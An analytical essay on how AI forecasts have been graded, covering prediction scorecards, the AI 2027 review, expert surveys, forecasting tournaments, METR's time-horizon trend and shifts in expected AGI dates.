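The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its authors grade them in the following edition, giving a reason for each grade without changing the original wording. Of the 69 predictions they have graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. The ten predictions made in 2025 included two hits and five partial hits, so their hit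 rate ranges from 20% to 70% depending on the same choice.

Anyone can dispute a grade because the reasons are public. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists among its hits a prediction that "dedicated AI alignment organisations" would receive more than $100 million in a year. Its reason is that Anthropic raised $450 million and said the money would support safety research. But Anthropic also builds and sells AI models, so a strict grader would ask how much of the money went to alignment.

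One-year deadlines allow forecasts to be graded quickly, but the grades don't distinguish a forecast that was too early from one that was wrong. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They graded this a miss a year later, but it has since come true. Another prediction was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections. They had to grade it before the results were known, so they called it partial.

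Rodney Brooks chose much longer deadlines. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is the seventh review. Many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it tests scepticism about hype well but can't show that the forecaster was too pessimistic about what came later.

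Yearly reviews let readers follow a prediction before it falls due. They also let the forecaster discuss what the list left out, which a hit rate doesn't measure. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has sections on what Brooks nearly got wrong and on developments he had failed to predict eight years earlier.

Later that year, Brooks (2026) said in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he would drop the old tables from his future updates, because few dates remained and many things had gone in directions that nobody expected in 2018. This is understandable, but the predictions still open will no longer be checked every year. He will keep reviewing the three subjects, along with his predictions for 2036 from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. One of these is that successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly instead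 of running general-purpose programs. This prediction will be harder to grade than a dated event, because people may disagree about which machines count as successful.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, describes how AI might progress up to the end of 2027. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual speed of progress with the predicted speed, so a quantity that had grown half as fast as predicted scored 0.5. Overall, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, one year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

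This measure shows the size of each error, but the overall score depends on how the graders combine the numbers. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. When they gave each prediction equal weight, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. At 84% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario fits into one year would take about 1.2 years.

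Grading the scenario's descriptive passages involved more discretion, and the authors judged most of them to be on pace. They gave themselves credit for a passage about companies instructing coding agents through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They did not think such use was especially common, but agents were working more independently, as the passage implied. They were stricter about the race between companies. The leading company in the scenario was three to nine months ahead, while they put the real lead among top US companies at zero to two months. None of these grades can show whether the most dramatic part of the scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, will happen.

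### Whether AI was writing 90% of code by September 2025

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. The prediction has a percentage and a deadline of about 10 September 2025, but it is hard to grade because Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

The verdict depends most on whose code is counted. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It was almost certainly false for the world as a whole. Even at Google, the chief executive had said in April only that "well over 30%" of new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. If AI wrote 90% of the code at companies like Anthropic and 30% of the code everywhere else, and those companies produced 1% of the world's code, AI's worldwide share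 would be 30.6%.

The exact deadline matters only for the narrower reading. Anthropic reported in early September that use of its programming tool, Claude Code, had grown more than tenfold in three months, so a few weeks could have made a difference inside a company that used it heavily. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years on a ten-year forecast. The same proportion of Amodei's six-month forecast is about five weeks, which would move his deadline to mid-October.

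The share of code written by AI depends on what people count, even in one company on one day. Suppose an AI model generates 900 lines, and the programmer throws away 600 of them and writes another 100 by hand. AI has written 90% of all the lines but only 75% of the finished program. Its share of the work could be lower still, since the programmer also had to decide what to build and check the result. If the programmer wrote 100 lines a day before using AI, the model has added to the output without reducing the amount of typing.

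| What the forecast is about | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All new code in the world | Miss |
| Lines generated at Anthropic | Possibly a hit, on Amodei's word |
| Lines in Anthropic's finished programs | Unclear without the company's data |
| All the work of programming | Miss |

"The code", with no qualification, most naturally means code in general, so Amodei's forecast was wrong. He later defended a narrower forecast than the one he made in March.

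### Easy predictions and the need for a baseline

Hit rates also reward people for predicting what was likely to happen anyway. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, reported that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. His next list, *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, begins with a prediction that artificial general intelligence will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets. According to Dan Luu, a software engineer who compared several forecasters' records in 2022, Caplan mostly bets against other people's extreme claims. This is a good way to expose exaggeration, but someone who uses it will never predict a big change until it is almost certain.

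A high score therefore means little without a baseline, which is the score that a simple rule or an ordinary well-informed person would have achieved on the same predictions. One way to adjust for it is

skill = (hit rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 for a forecaster who only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose an ordinary observer would have got 90% of Marcus's predictions right. His 94% then gives a skill of about 0.4. If the same observer would have got only 20% of the State of AI predictions right, that record of 48% gives a skill of 0.35, which is almost the same. Both baselines are invented, because nobody recorded what ordinary observers expected. The example also shows how fragile a short list is. With one more miss, Marcus's hit rate would be 88% and his skill would be negative.

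Setting a baseline afterwards is difficult because events seem more predictable once they have happened, so Armstrong ignored how difficult each prediction was. This lets trivial statements raise the score. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gave the prediction half marks.

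A better method is to have another forecaster answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking non-experts which of a new set of Kurzweil's predictions they agreed with, then comparing the results ten years later. This would remove hindsight, but it would not measure a futurist's skill at thinking of possibilities, which is often harder than judging those that someone else has described.

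### The dispute over futurists' records

Karnofsky wanted to know whether forecasts made decades ahead are hopeless, as sceptics about long-term AI forecasts often claim. In 2022 he asked the research firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and paid contractors to grade the predictions it found and rate their difficulty. Karnofsky's main results cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

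| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, without the ambiguous ones | Right, out of all | Right, difficult ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a crewed expedition in the works. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine", though he admitted he had no clear benchmark for that. He noted that other studies of futurists also tend to find that 40 to 50% of interesting predictions come true, although the forecasters often sounded much more certain than that.

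Luu reached a much harsher verdict by grading predictions strictly as written. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list and scored those whose predictions were precise enough. Kurzweil got 7%, Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon, a British business futurist, 10%. Luu and Armstrong graded different lists of Kurzweil's predictions, so their results aren't directly comparable. Strictness also makes a large difference. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50% on nine predictions from 2004, but thought a grader who gave credit for being roughly right would give him between 78% and 89%.

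Luu accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding in the futurists' favour, and some of the objections are sound. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which should count as misses. Arb marked some passages right that were hardly predictions, including a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, about technology and clearly dated, which is too few to support firm conclusions. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous or near misses.

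Luu's criticism of the Kurzweil figures is weaker. About 12% of all the grades for the 2019 list were "true". When Luu averaged the grades for each statement, only 3 of the 105 statements counted as true. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle. If seven graders give a statement 1 for true and one gives it 5 for false, the mean is 1.5, halfway to "weakly true". Averaging also cuts the share that is flatly false from 52% to 30%. Luu's result shows that the graders often disagreed, but it gives little reason to think Kurzweil was less accurate than the raw totals suggest.

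Luu also objected that graders had skipped statements, which can distort a total. For the 2019 list, each person graded 91 of the 105 statements on average, and leaving out the four who had skipped around made almost no difference. The objection is stronger for the 2009 list, where the nine volunteers each graded only about a third of the statements, although they did so in random order.

The two also disagree about what the record implies for AI. Karnofsky argued that modern forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual guesses because they rest on surveys, long reports and stated probabilities. Luu replied that attaching a probability to a poorly understood quantity doesn't improve the forecast, and pointed to the assumptions about future hardware in Cotra's model. Luu was right that a long report can depend on a weak guess, but Cotra's weak guess was about algorithms,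 which the model got badly wrong, while its hardware prices were close in the early years.

Luu found that the more accurate forecasters, such as Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s, knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. The less accurate ones tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. This pattern is plausible, but Luu chose the accurate group from memory after none of the futurists on the Wikipedia list did well, and would have been less likely to remember people who knew their subjects just as well but were wrong.

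Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so grading would have to take much less labor for a larger and less selective comparison. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried using OpenAI's models from 2024 to find and grade the predictions in an article by Asimov. The models found 15 predictions, 10 of which matched ones Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same grade as Arb. Where the grades differed, the models' grades were usually stricter.

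## Numerical and probability forecasts scored against results

The organisers of forecasting surveys and tournaments write their own questions and ask for numbers or probabilities, so they spend much less effort working out what a forecaster meant than people who grade predictions in old books do. Several groups have run such surveys and tournaments on AI since 2016, and many of their questions now have answers.

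### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code. For each task, they estimated how many years it would be until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years after the survey, using the experts' forecasts for five and a half years ahead to allow for the extra year. Levermore counted a task as feasible if someone had publicly achieved it by February 2023. Ten tasks qualified, although Levermore thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about nine, so the experts were nearly right about the overall pace.

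The experts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It would have been about 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times as close. To test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their dates randomly among the tasks and got a score of 0.31.

Levermore shuffled the probabilities only once and got an unusually bad arrangement, which makes the experts look better than they were. With the same rounded probabilities, the average score over all possible arrangements is about 0.27, and roughly one arrangement in nine scores at least as well as the experts did. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The experts therefore showed little skill at ranking the tasks.

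The score was poor partly because of Levermore's rounding. Levermore counted a task as 10% if the experts gave it a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten, although they must have meant slightly more than 10%. Using 20% for the twenty tasks between those two marks would improve the score to about 0.19.

AI had achieved six tasks although the experts' forecasts were counted as giving each only a 10% chance: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining moves in a game. It had not folded laundry or managed three feats in computer games, all of which the experts had thought at least as likely as not. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in coding and text generation, and more slowly in games and robotics. The result for games may partly reflect laboratories' lack of interest,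 since Levermore could check only what they had done, not what they could have done.

The experts did much worse on advanced mathematics. Their median date for AI that could prove and generate top-level theorems was 2066. AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 suggests that this date was about forty years too late, at least for the proving. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years, so scoring the forecasts again in 2026 would be much more informative than the 2023 scoring.

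The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In one survey, researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of creating a top-forty song, but gave a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within ten years. If AI created such a song within that time, the first answer would have a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.53.

### Steinhardt's forecasts on MATH and MMLU

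In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher in Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests. Two of them were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the program. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities.

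*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH by the end of June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, but the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on video, but somewhat slower on the altered images.

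The size of the error on MATH was partly luck, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast would have been slightly too high. But the same forecasters had expected a score of just over 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had considered surprisingly high. AI reached that level three years early, so they had underestimated progress regardless of the closing date.

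Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some of them look overconfident. To check the effect of this limit, Steinhardt pointed to a forecast made without it by Samotsvety, a group with a good record on other questions. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so the software was not the main problem.

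Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own distributions, and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%. Two questions are too few to rank forecasters reliably, especially since Steinhardt was judging a comparison that included Steinhardt's own forecasts.

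The MATH question also shows why a criterion has to specify the tools a model may use. A few weeks after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The organisers had ruled out running programs because many competition problems are easy for anyone who can use a computer to try a thousand possible answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts on particular threats and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other when they disagreed. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers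 were known by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on four tests, including QuALITY, which measures understanding of long texts:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
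| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' probability for this result gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' gives 0.84. The experts had thought the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but both groups were badly wrong. Some of the same superforecasters made the forecasts that moved the date in Cotra's model to about 2090.

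Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this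 median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

The institute has since assembled a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced that they would answer questions about once a month, and Longterm Wiki describes monthly reports of their answers. The reports give forecasts rather than accuracy scores, so they cannot yet show whether the experts forecast well. But asking the same people repeatedly can reveal a bias early. If forecasters use everything they know, their revisions should be about as likely to go up as down. If their median date for the same event keeps moving earlier, that suggests they are reacting too slowly.

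### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 who took part. Most had worked on or studied AI, though usually for no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than most AI researchers do.

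Five questions were about tests of AI models. RE-Bench has open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that human experts get 1. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in Python programs, Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions, OSWorld covers simple tasks on a desktop computer, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems. Some forecasters also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

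| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
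| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters' ranges for the five tests contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration, but only about a third of the forecasters gave valid ranges. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the last column may not reflect that change.

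The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median of the earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement guessed somewhat too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI measured under 19% for the same model.

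Some of the other results depended on how they were measured. The RE-Bench figure came from one model on five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better. Epoch AI reports that a major update to OSWorld in July changed most of its tasks, so the forecasts were not scored on quite the same test that the forecasters had in mind.

Of the tests, Cybench had the largest forecasting error. Some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Others thought the problems were hard and did not extend the existing trend. On SWE-Bench, where the median forecast was too high, forecasters had expected companies to tune their models for a test they often advertised.

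The revenue forecasts were even further off. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, removing about half the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, rather than 3.4-fold.

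The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The forecasters had underestimated how much models could help people without specialist training to make weapons.

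### METR's time horizon

Test scores stop being useful when models approach 100%. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure without a fixed maximum, called the 50% time horizon (Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

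METR first times people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about a quarter of the time.

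The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work without stopping. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of anyone's job. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people it timed were as new to them as a freelancer would be.

#### The 2025 trend and what followed

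Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of the best model at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports the extrapolation that AI would handle month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times as long as 50 minutes, so reaching it would take between seven and eight more doublings. At the seven-month pace, that would happen in late 2029.

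The original study also mentioned that the doubling time might have shortened to between three and five months in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that this estimate rested on only six data points, but it predicted later growth better than the seven-month doubling time did. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that the horizon had reached about 40 hours, or a working week, by November 2026. Twenty months of growth at the seven-month pace would have taken it from 50 minutes to only about six hours.

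Even people who followed the measure closely underestimated how fast it would rise. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and predicted more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure was far below 100 hours, so Cotra may have overcorrected, as some forecasters did after o3's result on FrontierMath.

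Long time horizons are hard to measure. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

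The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Plausible errors changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons, so it leaves their growth rate unchanged. The analysis could not rule out one bias that would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

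Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's revised time horizons are under 4 minutes for the first GPT-4 models in 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in those years came from passing through this easier range.

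### Whether the errors lean one way

On tests of AI ability, forecasters have mostly guessed too low. The result was above the median forecast on eleven of the thirteen such questions in Steinhardt's first round, the tournament and the AI Digest survey. If results were equally likely to fall above or below the median, eleven or more would fall above it about 1% of the time. Leaving out RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the forecasts were almost exact, gives nine out of eleven, and a count at least that high would happen about 3% of the time.

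Those calculations exaggerate the evidence because the questions are related. MATH and MMLU both appear twice, and the same improvements in language models raised the scores on most of the other tests. Organisers also choose tests on which AI still does badly. When the best score is 7%, a forecast of 13% can be too high by at most 6 points but too low by as many as 87, so large misses are nearly always underestimates. Counting only the direction of each error avoids this problem, but the choice of tests may still affect the count, since companies work hard to improve on tests that attract attention.

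The boldest forecasters have instead expected progress too soon. The *AI 2027* scenario had SWE-Bench scores reaching 85% in the summer of 2025, but they were still at 80.9% at the end of the year. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts by named people. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which the grader marked mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved the following year.

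The direction of the error also depends on the subject. Forecasters underestimated mathematics, coding, hacking and revenue, and overestimated robotics, games and public concern about technology. One of Cotra's ten other predictions for 2026 was that AI would not produce a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* records that by the summer she thought this had probably been too cautious.

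### Who forecast best

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, assigning about two and a half times as much probability to what happened, but they had no such advantage across all subjects. Steinhardt had guessed in 2022 that typical machine learning researchers would do worse than the paid forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. He had been comparing the paid forecasts with researchers' remarks in conversation, and experts seem to take more care when someone asks for numbers and keeps score.

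Trend lines did as well as anyone in the tournament, but they can't help much when a test is new. In 2021 there were only a few results for MATH, all of them low, and extending them would have missed the jump to 50%. A longer record creates a different problem, because the forecaster must choose where the trend begins. In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, depending on which models it included. Starting from the horizon of 5.3 hours it reported for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, they lead to very different forecasts for a year later:

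| Models included | Doubling time | Projected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

The middle line came closest to the reported 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Nobody could have known in January that that line would be the best choice. The full record gave the smoothest trend and the most recent models gave the most current, but both were wrong by a factor of about two.

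Any forecast that assumes a constant doubling time will also fail if AI starts to speed up AI research substantially. METR looked for this speedup in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't use it to adjust their trend lines.

### What benchmark accuracy says about human-level AI

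The institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including human extinction. This evidence is limited because few of the questions were about AI, and the institute compared accuracy with views on risk, not with predicted dates for human-level AI.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 for their forecasts on the five benchmarks, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap that large between the two averages would arise by chance 39% of the time, so the survey does not show that either group forecast the benchmarks better.

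Two forecasters can predict the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, in which case results on those benchmarks can't show which of them is right. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expected human-level AI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that it was decades away. Epoch AI explains that a crucial difference between them was how well they thought progress towards it could be judged from benchmark scores.

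Performance on ordinary work is more useful for settling this, and so far it is much less impressive than the test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that staff gave to AI. Extending METR's measure to the leading models of September 2026 gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam found that this was 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes).

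Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15% of real tasks were impossible, a model would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85). With a success curve like GPT-5's, this would make the model's 80% horizon more than five times shorter, which is still far less than a factor of 133. Naam also had to estimate METR's measure for these models from a general index of AI ability, which adds uncertainty.

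Other evidence supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

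Customers paid far more for AI than even forecasters with short timelines expected. This revenue is good evidence that AI is useful but weaker evidence that it is close to human level, because a model can be worth paying for long before it can replace the person using it, as long as checking and correcting its work takes less time than doing the work alone.

The benchmark forecasts also covered only a few years, and the tests may not be useful for forecasting much longer. The best score on FrontierMath in 2025 was 40.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest set of problems, which leaves almost no further improvement to forecast.

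One question in the 2022 tournament directly tests views on human-level AI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, so the question will hardly distinguish between the two groups.

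## How the expected date of human-level AI has moved

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but forecasters have changed their predicted dates many times. The pattern of those changes is evidence of how well they use new information.

### Why forecasters change their dates

The best reason to revise a forecast is new evidence. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared the year's progress with a fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which METR's 50% time horizon might already have reached eight hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about 210 days, but the absence of very large jumps was a reason to give less weight to the earliest dates.

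Other revisions happen because the old date has passed. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as a miss. In January 2026 he predicted it would happen by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. The new date may be right, but the most obvious reason for the revision is the missed deadline.

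Changing the definition of human-level AI can hide a revision to a forecast, because the date stays the same while the event becomes easier or harder to achieve. In September 2026 Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Anyone who had forecast AGI for 2026 could quote them as proof that the forecast was correct, although the AI of 2026 does not meet the definition used in the main surveys of researchers.

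Comparing two different statistics can make a revision look larger than it was. The *AI 2027* scenario was set in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely single year, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. The Washington Post later compared 2027 with his new median of about 2030, which made the delay look a year longer than it was. The Post and several other newspapers also compared 2027 with the output of a new model, which by default used Eli Lifland's estimates instead of Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects these comparisons and lists the old medians.

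### The drift test

Plotting each forecast date against the year the forecast was made shows how expectations have moved. If the date slips by a year for every year that passes, the line has a slope of 1 and the event stays equally far off. A flat line means the forecast date hasn't changed, and a falling line means the event is getting closer faster than the forecaster expected. Good's estimate moved from 1978 to 1994 between 1962 and 1970, a slope of 2.

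Some slippage in the expected date is reasonable, because every year without human-level AI rules out the earliest dates. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next twenty years starts with a median ten years away. After four years without it, sixteen possible years remain and the median is eight years away, so the date has slipped by two years in four, a slope of 0.5. If the chance of arrival in the coming year stays the same for as long as AI has not arrived, the slope is 1. A slope between 0 and 1 may reflect only the passage of time, but the line should fall only if new evidence suggests that AI is closer than expected.

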